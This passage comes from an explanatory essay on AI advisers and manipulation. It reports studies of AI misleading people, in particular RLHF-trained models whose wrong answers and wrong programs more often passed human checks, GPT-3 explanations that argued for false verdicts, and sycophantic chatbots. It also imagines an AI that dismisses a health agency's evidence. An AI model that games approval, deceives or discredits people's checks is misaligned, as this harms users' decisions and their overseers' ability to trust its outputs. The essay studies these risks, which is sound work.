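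A risk score for reoffending is much harder to check. The usual explanation is a list of feature scores like those Li and Yin altered. A judge can study the list and still not know whether the defendant will reoffend, partly because no information available at the time can settle the question. The AI can also give plausible reasons for a wrong prediction or poor reasons for a correct one, so a list that matches the judge's intuitions is only weak evidence that the prediction is correct. The difficulty of checking may be one reason the altered scores changed people's decisions.

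The same format of explanation can help a reader check one answer but not another. A reader can verify that Einstein was born in Ulm from a highlighted sentence in a trusted reference work, but cannot verify that a film review is positive from its highlighted enthusiastic phrases, since the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

Fok and Weld compared 29 tasks from published experiments. On the five where they judged that the explanations let people verify the AI's answers, people and AI together did better than either alone. This happened on only three of the other 24, where the AI's answers and confidence scores had the same effect without any explanation. The pattern is striking, but five tasks are not many, and Fok and Weld decided which explanations enabled verification after the results were public. They also accept that an explanation can help by exposing an obvious flaw, as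 when an AI that looks for lung cancer highlights a mark outside the lung.

For a single decision, they think it matters more that people can check an explanation than that it is faithful to the AI's reasoning. An AI could guess that a maze has a solution and draw the path afterwards, and nobody would be worse off, because anyone can check the path by following it. People can't check Li and Yin's invented scores this way. Over many decisions, faithfulness matters more, because people who know how an adviser works can learn when to doubt it.

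### When training weakens the check

A check is useful only if wrong answers tend to fail it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes wrong answers harder to catch. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way to train chatbots. People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training pushes the first model towards outputs with high predicted ratings.

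The researchers trained small language models on two tasks and had people judge outputs from before and after the training. In the first task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. In the second, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it and write their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgements.

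For the passages, Wen and colleagues tried one reward based on people's judgements of similar arguments and another based on chatbot users' general preferences. They had too few human ratings of programs, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. A pilot study had shown that people mostly wrote a few simple tests themselves.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
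| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passages, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general user preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the model was correct. The evaluators didn't become careless. They used the full three minutes on the passages with both the untrained and the trained model, and they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests on the trained model's programs. The untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but some of the trained model's wrong programs passed every test. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so evaluators depended more on tests. When the researchers trained models on correctness itself, the models' wrong outputs misled people far less often.

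Later work has weakened this 2024 result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training had cut the passages to about a tenth of their average length. By another AI model's estimate, more than 85% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to determine the right answer. The reward models were never given the passage, so they could reward persuasive arguments but had no way to check whether those arguments were true.

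Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training on general user preferences, this time with full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again, the newer model's accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as its reward rose, so the missing text may not have been the only cause of the original result.

The critics did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model. The programming setup had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code. The critics would still be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on programs. Wen's team stands by its claim. It replied, in the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, that cutting text is common in training software and that withholding the passage imitated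 supervisors with no time to read it.

The critics accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead people. Carroll also co-wrote Williams and colleagues' study, in which models learned to mislead simulated users. The critics doubt that Wen and colleagues showed how often standard training leads models to mislead people. They do not dispute that people with time, tools and a financial reason to be right accepted many more wrong programs from a model whose training had rewarded passing the kind of test those people would write.

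A weakened check can also make people too confident. Suppose an adviser is right 70% of the time and its right answers always pass a person's check. If 30% of its wrong answers also pass, the probability that a passing answer is right is $0.7/(0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3)$, or 89%. If training raises the share of wrong answers that pass to 48%, about the figure for programs, that probability falls to 83%. Someone who doesn't know about the change will still think it is 89%.

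### Checking the reasons

People who can't check an answer may judge the reasons given for it instead. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when those reasons are deceptive. They had 589 people in the United States each rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw feedback from an AI and could change their answer. About half the participants saw only a verdict, such as "This is FALSE", and the rest also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an early language model. Around half of the feedback was deceptive, calling true headlines false or false ones true.

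A deceptive verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points. Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points on true headlines and 0.29 on false ones. Danry and colleagues did not preregister this last comparison, and the difference may partly reflect what people believed at the start. Someone who already doubts a false headline can lower their rating only a little after an honest explanation, but can raise it a lot after a deceptive one.

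Checking an argument means asking whether the conclusion follows from the facts and whether the facts are true. Participants seem to have partly managed the first, since deceptive explanations about false headlines were less convincing, by 0.35 points, when their conclusions didn't follow. Checking the facts was harder, because the screen showed little more than the headline, the AI's feedback and the rating scales. People who did better on a test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers were not significantly better protected. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, also found that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were more inclined to believe it after a deceptive explanation.

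An explanation can make people feel that they have examined the advice when they have only examined what the adviser told them. To verify the advice, they need at least one fact from another source.

### Depending on people who can check

A patient usually can't check a diagnosis or the reasons for it. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, call this epistemic dependence, where people receive guidance but often lack the knowledge to verify it independently. Explaining more may not help. Fok and Weld cite research on groups which found that people who can't solve a problem must still know enough to recognise a correct solution when shown one. A patient looking at a scan may not know enough to do that, however carefully the doctor explains it.

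A patient who cannot check a doctor's advice can still be right to rely on it, even if the treatment happens to go badly. The patient can reasonably rely on the doctor's record, on a licensing board that can remove bad doctors and on the possibility of a second opinion. An AI adviser would need equivalents, such as tests by an independent laboratory, a regulator with access to records of its errors or a specialist who reviews its advice.

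A track record is most useful when it is specific and current. In the 100-question example, an overall record of 80% would lead someone to follow all the advice, while separate records for each half would show them which half to ignore. Somebody also has to keep testing the adviser, because records from before the faulty update would mislead people after it.

Kim and colleagues examined how people who depend on an expert respond when AI catches the expert's mistake. In their simulation, 157 people chose university courses with the help of a human adviser and could not check the choices themselves. In half the versions, the adviser overlooked an invalid course. Depending on the version, the adviser then found the problem in a rule book, asked an AI to check the plan, or worked with an AI that flagged the problem automatically. Everyone ended up with a valid schedule.

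People still trusted the adviser less after a mistake. Without AI, they rated the adviser's trustworthiness at 85 out of 100 on average when there was no mistake and 64 when there was a corrected one. When the adviser asked the AI for help, the averages were 83 and 67. People were also less willing to return to an adviser who had made a mistake. Finding the mistake did not significantly increase trust in the AI, and there was no significant difference between an AI the adviser called on and one that worked automatically.

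Each version had fewer than 30 participants, so the study could have missed small differences. The AI was always right, so people had little evidence for judging it. Kim and colleagues measured trust and intentions after one session, not whether people followed later advice.

It is reasonable to trust an adviser less after a real mistake. But people who can't check advice may not realise that another adviser has made mistakes they never saw. If they judge advisers by the mistakes they see, an organisation that openly corrects its errors will look worse than one that conceals them. Independent checks would then protect people without earning the adviser any trust, and a system rewarded for being trusted would have an incentive to hide corrections. Publishing error rates for all advisers would reduce this problem, because people who see one adviser make a mistake could check how often others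 do.

### Possible, cheap or prompted

A designer could leave people able to check the advice, make checking easy, or prompt them to do it. Leaving them able to check is the minimum, and an adviser that hides its sources or demands an instant decision fails to do even that. But the ability to check can be of little use without enough time. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had the passage but only three minutes, and most people would need about fifteen minutes to read that much text.

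Making advice easier to check usually helps more. An adviser can link to the exact sentence that supports a claim, show its calculation or draw the path through a maze. Fok and Weld expect that even a path drawn 90% of the way would help, because the person would only have to find the rest. But this is risky because the designer also chooses which checks are easy. A chatbot can cite the only study that supports its claim, and a model trained to pass simple tests will tend to pass the simple tests that people write. An easy check protects people only if a wrong answer would probably fail it.

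Prompts, such as a forced pause or a request to open the source, take time and effort. Fok and Weld suggest that easily verified explanations could make such prompts more effective by reducing both. Choosing where to prompt also helps. In the 100-question example, a perfect check of every answer in the weak half raises the best total from 82.5 to 91.25, while checking the strong half as well adds only another 3.75. Honest confidence figures are therefore useful even to people who can check, because they can use them to decide where to start, and logs of checking behaviour could show whether they do. Prompting doesn't help someone who can't carry out the check. For example, a notice telling patients to verify a diagnosis mainly shifts the blame for a mistake onto them.

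Making ordinary factual advice easy to check seems the right standard. Prompts to check it are justified when the adviser is unsure and a mistake would be serious. When people can't check the advice themselves, the designer should give them access to someone who can.

### Free to check and still misled

An adviser can manipulate a person even when that person has an easy and perfectly accurate way to check the advice. Suppose the sceptic in the 100-question example now has such a check, but skips it and follows the advice whenever the display shows at least 95%.

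| Display | Answers the sceptic checks | Right answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | All 100 | 95 |
| Stretched | The weak half | 91.25 |
| Fixed | None | 80 |

The stretched and fixed displays gave better results than the honest one when the sceptic couldn't check the answers, but they give worse results now that the sceptic can. With the fixed display, the sceptic gets 15 fewer answers right. The answers are no harder to check, but a false 97% makes checking seem unnecessary.

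An adviser can also leave people free to check its advice, then discredit the evidence they find. Danry and colleagues imagine a reader who asks an AI whether vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis. The AI says yes and describes two real manufacturing processes. The reader is still sceptical and consults a public health agency's website. The AI then dismisses the site as too limited and insists that its own explanation reflects the current scientific consensus.

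People can also be right not to check, because checking every answer from a far more accurate adviser would waste nearly all of the effort. Fok and Weld give the example of experienced photographers, who often leave a camera's automatic exposure on but override it in snow, where they know it can fail. They don't need to verify every reading because they know when to expect errors.

Whether a fall in checking is manipulation therefore depends on two things: whether the adviser's accuracy justifies the fall, and whether people would start checking again if the adviser got worse, which is the sensitivity test. They would have a reason to with the honest display but not with the fixed one.

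Checking is also better at finding false statements than omissions. The sceptic could find nothing wrong after looking up every statement from the adviser that selects which past successes and mistakes to mention. Someone would probably have to tell the sceptic that the adviser had chosen those statements for their effect.

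## Whether the person would accept the influence if told about it

Suppose the sceptic in the 100-question example learns that the adviser has been choosing which past successes and mistakes to mention. The sceptic might resent this, or might not mind because the statements were true and led to more right answers. The sceptic might also start ignoring the statements, or keep responding as before.

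An influence passes the approval test if the person would approve of it once they knew how it worked, and the disclosure test if it would still work once they knew. An influence can pass one test and fail the other, and the main philosophical accounts of manipulation disagree about what changes when the person knows how the influence works.

### Influence that stays hidden

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. Persuasion and coercion happen in the open, so a person who gives in to a threat can explain why afterwards, whereas a manipulated person does not fully understand why they acted as they did. Susser and colleagues think awareness matters more than rationality, because once people notice an influence, they can weigh it like any other consideration.

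Susser and colleagues illustrate this with two stories about someone who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. In one, friends openly parade martinis in front of the person, who gives in. That is a bad influence but not manipulation, because the person could see it and resist. In the other, friends who know that the person worries about gaining weight secretly agree to post articles about the calories in alcohol. The person reads the articles and decides not to drink, which the person already believed was the better choice. Susser and colleagues call this manipulation, because the person would later discover that other people's plans had shaped a decision that had seemed to be the person's own. The adviser that selects true facts about itself influences the sceptic in much the same way.

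Cass Sunstein, who co-introduced the term "nudge", objects that it is hard to say what must be disclosed, such as whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues reply that people can rely on reliable assumptions, and anyone can guess roughly why the warnings are there. The warnings would be manipulative if the alcohol industry had secretly paid for them to turn smokers into drinkers. By this standard, an adviser needn't explain every design choice, but people reasonably assume that a confidence figure is the adviser's own estimate, and with the stretched display it isn't.

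This account also requires someone to intend the influence to stay hidden. But *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that AI could manipulate people without anyone intending it, and that this may be a greater threat than people deliberately using AI to manipulate others.

### Manipulation in the open

The main counterexample to the hidden-influence account is the open guilt trip. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, uses the philosopher Anne Barnhill's case of Janice, who has booked a trip to New York that her father Mike thinks is too dangerous. He keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, knowing how guilty this will make her feel, and she cancels. Janice may know exactly what Mike is doing. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, accept that manipulation can be open and treat covertness as a useful sign of manipulation, though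 one that is absent in cases like this.

Susser and colleagues reply that Janice either could not resist, in which case Mike coerced her, or could resist and acted on a bad reason. This seems too simple, because pressure that a person could resist may still work on her even when she sees through it. Klenk describes Zaire, an expert in online marketing who does not plan to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows how the targeting works and tries to ignore it, but begins to doubt her decision anyway.

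If manipulation has to be hidden, it stops being manipulation when the target notices it. A car salesman who plays on buyers' pride would then manipulate only the buyers who fail to notice, even though he treats them all the same way. Klenk argues that this view makes manipulation partly a matter of luck, puts some of the blame on victims, and encourages governments to educate the public instead of restraining manipulators. Susser and colleagues can answer part of this objection, because in practice they assess strategies that are likely to manipulate people, whether or not a particular attempt succeeds. But a developer could still exploit a bias, publish a notice about it, and claim that informed users can no longer be manipulated.

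Klenk's alternative is the definition mentioned earlier, on which manipulators disregard whether their method reveals reasons to the person they influence. He first called this careless influence. He now calls it the indifference view because, as he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*, "carelessness" suggested laziness, and many manipulators scheme carefully.

Klenk's definition of manipulation is broad enough to cover parents who choose whatever method will get a small child into a coat, and officials who choose a nudge because it works better than an explanation. He accepts this breadth because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong.

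The stretched display fits the definition well, because its designers chose the figures only for their effect on people's final answers. But taken literally, the definition would also cover an honest display that a designer chose only because it scored best. One of two identical screens could then count as manipulative while the other did not. That may be a fair judgement of the designers, but a user deciding whether to accept the figures needs a test of the influence itself.

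### What an informed person would endorse

*Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) offers such a test, based on a statement's effects rather than the system's intentions. The test has to cover true statements that mislead, as when a politician whose plan will raise everyone's taxes says that "some people may have to pay higher taxes". Tarsney also doesn't want developers or regulators to decide what people ought to believe. If a system hid evidence of a vaccine's side effects, he would still want to count that as deception, even though it might lead people to the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe.

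His standard is therefore what the person would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. These have two parts:

- The person has seen all the available information relevant to the question or choice. "Available" means available to humanity as a whole, for example on the public internet.
- The person has had enough time to think, given how difficult the question or choice is.

The conditions are only semi-ideal because the person needn't reason well or draw the right conclusions, so researchers could, at least roughly, put real people in these conditions and see what they decide.

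A statement is deceptive if it tends to move a person's beliefs further from those they would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. Suppose someone thinks a claim is 30% likely to be true and would settle on 60% after seeing all the evidence. A statement that lowers their estimate to 20% is deceptive, and so is one that raises it to 95%, which is further from 60% than their original 30%. A statement is manipulative if it tends to move a person's choice away from the one they would endorse. To endorse a belief or choice is to judge, from the informed position, that it is appropriate for the person's actual situation.

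Tarsney thinks manipulation doesn't have to be covert, because advertisements and political messages can manipulate people who recognize them as such. He also doesn't object to bypassing deliberation as such. People may follow a very trustworthy adviser without thinking, and they might well endorse doing so on reflection.

In the 100-question example, the relevant information includes the adviser's record in each half. After seeing that record, the sceptic would endorse following the advice only in the strong half. The table uses Li and Steyvers's equation from the first section to calculate what the sceptic believes without the record.

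| Half | Figure shown | Sceptic's belief that the advice is right | What the record supports | What the sceptic does | What the sceptic would endorse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | 90% (honest) | 59% | 90% | Ignores it | Following it |
| Strong | 97% (stretched or fixed) | 84% | 90% | Follows it | Following it |
| Weak | 70% (honest) | 27% | 70% | Ignores it | Ignoring it |
| Weak | 80% (stretched) | 39% | 70% | Ignores it | Ignoring it |
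| Weak | 97% (fixed) | 84% | 70% | Follows it | Ignoring it |

The stretched display brings the sceptic's beliefs closer to the record in both halves than the honest display does, and it leads to the choices the sceptic would endorse. By Tarsney's definition, it doesn't manipulate the sceptic. In the weak half, the fixed display does, because it takes the sceptic's belief past 75%, the point at which following the advice looks worthwhile. This is so even though it also brings that belief closer to the record (84% is nearer to 70% than 27% is).

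The verdict depends on the question being asked and the person reading the display. If the question is what the adviser estimated, the stretched display deceives the sceptic, who thinks the estimate was 97% and would otherwise know it was 90%. It also manipulates someone who takes the figures at face value, by leading them to follow the advice in the weak half. Tarsney's definition is based on what a statement "tends" to do, so a designer would have to know who is reading the display before deciding whether it is manipulative.

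Tarsney's definition can also count honest mistakes as deception, since an adviser that sincerely gives a wrong answer moves people away from what they would believe after seeing all the evidence. Berger (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, objects that definitions like this include simple cases and miss what makes strategic deception dangerous. Berger would require the system to have internal states that work like beliefs and desires: it must represent a claim as false, aim for someone to believe it, and act as it does because it expects this to produce the belief. Berger's definition is a better guide for researchers looking inside a system for signs of scheming. But a false figure does the same damage to someone choosing a mortgage whether or not the adviser meant to deceive, and Tarsney's definition covers both cases.

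### Bringing people closer to semi-ideal conditions

The direct way to apply Tarsney's definition is to compare what people believe at the start, what they believe after hearing from the AI, and what they endorse after thorough research. Tarsney estimates that testing one model this way would take thousands of hours of human work, and developers can easily produce many variants of each model. He therefore proposes two safeguards that could work at a larger scale.

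One safeguard is a defensive system, an AI trained to detect misleading statements from other AIs and add the context they leave out. Developers could reward it for comments that move people towards the conclusions others reached after long research. In the 100-question example, it might put "right on 45 of 50 questions like this" next to the stretched 97%. Tarsney thinks such systems could have an advantage even over more capable ones, because leading people towards what they would believe on reflection is usually easier than leading them away from it.

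He calls the other safeguard extreme transparency. AI-generated content would carry a record of the exact model that produced it, the prompt and the full unedited output. Readers could see from the prompt whether someone had told the model to sound confident. They could see from the unedited output whether other software had changed the model's stated confidence, for example from 90% to 97%. But if training had taught the model to say 97%, the unedited output would also say 97%, and the record would not reveal the problem.

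Tarsney also considers an earlier proposal that people ask a truthful AI whether they would change their minds after a day of independent research. That could help, but people may not think to ask, and a capable system could discourage them from asking by building trust it hasn't earned.

### Telling the sceptic about the stretched display

Whether the stretched display passes the disclosure test depends on what the sceptic learns. If the designer reveals only the formula, the sceptic converts 97% back to 90%, treats that as 59%, and goes back to ignoring the advice, so the score falls from 82.5 to 75. If the designer also reveals that the adviser is right on 45 of 50 questions when it shows 97%, the sceptic follows the advice in the strong half and the score stays at 82.5. But that is because of the record, which would work just as well beside an honest 90%, so the overstatement helps only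 while the sceptic doesn't know the record.

Real people may not adjust so well when told about an influence. In the experiment by Li, Yang and colleagues, learning about the miscalibration did not restore people's accuracy. An influence can therefore persist after disclosure because people are unable to correct for it, and this does not count in its favour. Klenk quotes the philosopher Allen Wood, who finds it "more appalling than reassuring" that advertising can manipulate people without deceiving them.

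The approval test is needed for these cases. The judgements below are plausible guesses, not findings.

| Influence | Would people approve once told? | Would it still work? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practice with feedback | Probably | Yes |
| Stretched display | Some would | Not if they discount the figures |
| A chatbot that sounds hurt when people ignore its advice | Probably not | Often |
| A false message that the AI is still thinking | Probably not | Probably not |

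An influence can fail the disclosure test without being manipulative, because some legitimate methods depend on people not knowing exactly when they are in use. An adviser could occasionally plant a known error to see whether a doctor is checking its work, then correct it at once. This wouldn't work if the doctor knew which answers were planted, but it could work if the doctor knew only about the policy. A fair version of the test is whether the influence would still work if people knew the general rule. The stretched display fails this version too, because anyone who knows the formula can undo it on every question.

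The test should also be hypothetical, so that the result depends on whether people would accept the influence if they understood it. A developer then cannot pass the test by publishing a notice that nobody reads, and the result doesn't depend on whether a particular user finds out. This avoids much of Klenk's objection to making manipulation depend on the victim's awareness.

### Agreeing in advance

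The sceptic might still want the stretched display. Someone who knows they tend to reject good advice could ask for figures that correct for this, much as a short-sighted person asks for glasses. They would be making the decision themselves, and the correction would serve a goal they already had.

But spectacles pass both tests. They work just as well when the wearer knows how lenses bend light, whereas people who know how a display inflates its figures have a reason to deflate them. A better comparison is a watch that someone sets five minutes fast to avoid being late. It works only when they forget to subtract the five minutes. Setting your own watch fast is fine, but most people would object if a colleague secretly did it for them.

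*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) claims that deception and a lack of transparency always circumvent rational decision-making, and so harm the process by which people decide, whatever the result. If that is right, consent cannot remove the problem, but the claim seems too strong for someone who asked for the correction. They respond to a false figure each time they see 97%, but they made a reasoned decision to use the display.

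People who share the goal may still object to the method. Susser and colleagues quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose the furniture for his own apartment even though a decorator might do it better. One sceptic may care only about getting the right answers, while another may want to judge the adviser personally and accept a few more mistakes. A designer can't tell from the scores which kind of sceptic someone is, so they have to ask.

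Anyone who asks people to consent in advance to false figures should also offer them the adviser's record or practice with feedback. Someone who could have either has little reason to choose false figures. Advance consent is most persuasive when neither is available or the person has tried them without success.

### When approval proves little

People's approval is weak evidence if the influence itself produced it. If the mortgage adviser persuades a homeowner to care about monthly payments instead of total cost, the homeowner may sincerely approve afterwards. Franklin and colleagues point out that this can happen gradually, without anyone planning it. A system learns someone's preferences and adapts to them, which changes the person's behaviour and so their preferences. Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions don't prevent this, because they add information and time but leave any altered goals in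 place.

Approval can also come from habit. Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026), in *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, apply Simone Natale's idea of "banal deception" to chatbots. They are concerned about influence that becomes easy to accept because it is part of default settings and ordinary conversation, and because users help deceive themselves. They suggest adding friction to make users more aware of this influence.

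Researchers could reduce both problems by describing the influence to people who have never used the adviser and asking whether they would accept it. Their opinions aren't automatically better than those of long-term users, since people can learn from a good adviser what they really want. But if they reject an influence that long-term users accept, researchers should find out whether the long-term users have learned something or just got used to the influence.

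Flattery poses a different problem because people may like it even when they recognise it. People who rated the sycophantic chatbots highly might still enjoy the praise after learning that those chatbots praise everyone, but that doesn't mean they want it to affect how much they rely on the chatbots. We need to know whether they would accept a warm tone that led them to more wrong answers, and a thumbs-up for a pleasant conversation doesn't show that.

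General consent at sign-up is even weaker evidence. A clause that allows an adviser to "personalise how it presents information" would cover the honest, stretched and fixed displays equally, so agreeing to it can't show which of them the person would accept. Franklin and colleagues define an informed decision as one in which the person comprehends the choice, has accurate information, is free from manipulation and understands the AI's influence. Using such a decision to show that an influence isn't manipulative is therefore circular, unless somebody obtains the person's consent without using that influence. For example, an adviser that uses a warm tone should drop it when asking whether people mind it.

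For consent to the stretched display to be meaningful, the person would have to be told that the figures overstate the adviser's confidence and why, and be able to switch back at any time. The consent would also have to expire. Suppose the sceptic agrees to the display, then spends a year using an honest adviser at work and learns to take confidence figures at face value. The same stretched figures would now make them rely on the adviser too much. The correction therefore needs regular checks, and the person may eventually do better without it.

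## How laws and developers' rules draw the line

Regulators and developers have both written rules about covertness, biases and consent, but they combine these criteria differently. The most relevant provisions of the European Union's AI Act are Article 5(1)(a), which forbids some kinds of manipulation, and Article 14, which requires the makers of certain systems to help people avoid overreliance. Developers' rules for their own models are stricter in some respects, but depend mostly on the developers to enforce them.

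### What the EU forbids

Article 5(1)(a) has applied since 2 February 2025. The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the European Commission interprets it, although only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission thinks authorities should read the ban narrowly, partly because the fines are so high.

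The ban applies only if four conditions hold together:

- Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. This means that they appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
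- The result causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to those people or to others.

Subliminal techniques work without people's awareness. The Commission's examples include images shown too briefly to notice, and misdirection, which draws attention to one thing so that people miss another. An adviser that hides its mistakes by talking about its successes might be using misdirection, but most of the examples concern perception.

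Purposefully manipulative techniques undermine people's autonomy, typically by exploiting cognitive biases or psychological vulnerabilities. The ban also covers influence that people notice but can't resist, so an open guilt trip could qualify. Deceptive techniques deceive people, or are meant to, by presenting false or misleading information.

Nobody has to intend the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully". The Commission notes that a system can learn to manipulate from its training data or human feedback, and to deceive because deception improves its performance. A team reward could have this effect if it taught an adviser to show false confidence figures.

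The Commission makes an exception for manipulation that is "merely incidental" if the developer has taken suitable precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. It also generally excludes a chatbot's accidental falsehoods if the developer warns users about them, adds safeguards and keeps the system out of sensitive areas such as health. It will be hard to decide what counts as incidental. Meta's researchers did not intend to produce a chatbot that said "Bye! Sending Love!", but their reward for heart emojis favoured that behaviour, so it seems more than incidental.

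The Commission says that to make an informed decision, people need to understand their options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system might affect their behaviour. Few users of any adviser know that much, so the definition of an appreciable impairment matters a great deal. The Commission describes such an impairment as a substantial reduction in someone's ability to make informed and autonomous decisions.

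Following EU consumer law, authorities can ask whether a technique is likely to impair the decisions of an average person in the group it affects, without having to prove that it has already changed anyone's behaviour. Consumer law also recognises that accurate information can be presented in a misleading way, and that average consumers can have cognitive biases. Where a system tailors its influence to individuals, authorities can consider a particular person instead. If they looked only at the average user, they could miss that the stretched display, which helps the sceptic, misleads someone who takes its figures at face value.

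The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. To decide whether it is significant, the Commission considers how severe, widespread and lasting it is, whether people can recover from it, and how vulnerable they are. Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation, again only if the harm is significant.

### Where the Commission puts persuasion

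The Commission says the ban does not apply to lawful persuasion, which is open about the system's aims, gives people accurate and relevant information and helps them evaluate it. Persuasion can appeal to emotions as well as reason. Manipulation usually involves hidden techniques that lead people to decisions they might not make if they knew everything that was influencing them, and it often benefits the manipulator at those people's expense.

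Two of the Commission's examples involve systems that analyse customers' emotions to influence them. One does so openly to give customers better support, which the Commission considers persuasion. The other secretly looks for the moment when a customer is most likely to buy and then offers products at higher prices, which the Commission considers manipulation. The systems differ in whether customers know about the analysis and in who benefits.

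Consent can make even subliminal techniques acceptable. The Commission describes an AI system that uses them to help people learn a foreign language faster. The Commission does not consider this manipulation if the system operates transparently and users freely choose it after learning about the techniques. By the same reasoning, someone could ask for a stretched display to correct their excessive distrust.

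The Commission also imagines a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The ban does not cover this chatbot because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and unavoidable, and the long-term health benefits outweigh it. The ban also does not cover training exercises that imitate fraudulent emails, even when they exploit people's biases without their knowledge.

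The Commission still describes the techniques in those training exercises as manipulative. It agrees with the philosophers who think an influence can be manipulative even when its aim is good. Article 5(1)(a) covers only manipulation that is likely to do serious damage, so an adviser can manipulate people without violating it.

### What the EU will require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many systems used in employment, education, migration and access to essential services, as well as some AI in regulated products. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, current as of 27 July 2026, requires providers to supply these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their abilities and limits, interpret their output correctly and override it. Those people must also be able to stay aware of automation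 bias, which the article describes as a "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output.

This requirement does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it that July through amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the rules for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in the listed areas and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in products covered by certain safety laws. A system that ranks job applicants would probably fall under the earlier date, and a skin-lesion classifier sold as a medical device under the later one.

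Article 14 may also apply less fully to some products. A new clause, shown in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), can limit several requirements, including human oversight, where product-safety law already offers equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and requirements the clause affects.

The Omnibus also added bans to Article 5 on a different subject. The Slovenian regulator's guide, AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, describes new bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent. The bans apply from 2 December 2026.

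Article 14 comes closer than Article 5 to requiring reliance calibration, but awareness of automation bias is only a small part of calibration. In the 100-question example, someone who follows all the advice needs to know to stop following it on the weak half, and a general warning about overreliance doesn't identify that half. The warning could even make the sceptic worse off, because the sceptic relies on the advice too little, which the clause on automation bias doesn't cover. The duties to explain the system's limits and help people interpret its output would be more useful, especially if providers met them by publishing an accuracy record for each half.

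Awareness may not change behaviour much either, as Li, Yang and colleagues found when they told people about an AI's miscalibrated confidence. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider could warn a recruiter about overreliance while the recruiter's employer demands a decision every thirty seconds. The analysis also finds that a legal requirement of awareness would be hard to enforce.

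Article 14 has a more concrete safeguard for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. In general, nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it, though the EU or a member state can waive this for some police, border and asylum work. An authority can check much more easily whether two people verified a match than whether one person remained aware of a bias.

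### What developers ask of their own models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its general-access Claude models to behave. Anthropic treats it as the final authority for Claude's training and instructions. Under the June 2026 text, Claude may influence people only through "legitimate epistemic actions", such as sharing evidence, giving demonstrations or making well-reasoned arguments. It may appeal to emotions or self-interest if the appeal is accurate and relevant, but it should never use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases.

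Several of the constitution's rules resemble the criteria in the earlier sections. Claude should not convey more or less confidence than it has, which is close to the truth test. It should not create false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis, which would rule out citing an old test result to hide a recent loss of accuracy. In a version of the approval test, Anthropic treats it as a warning sign of manipulation if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is trying to influence someone, or expects the person would be upset to find out.

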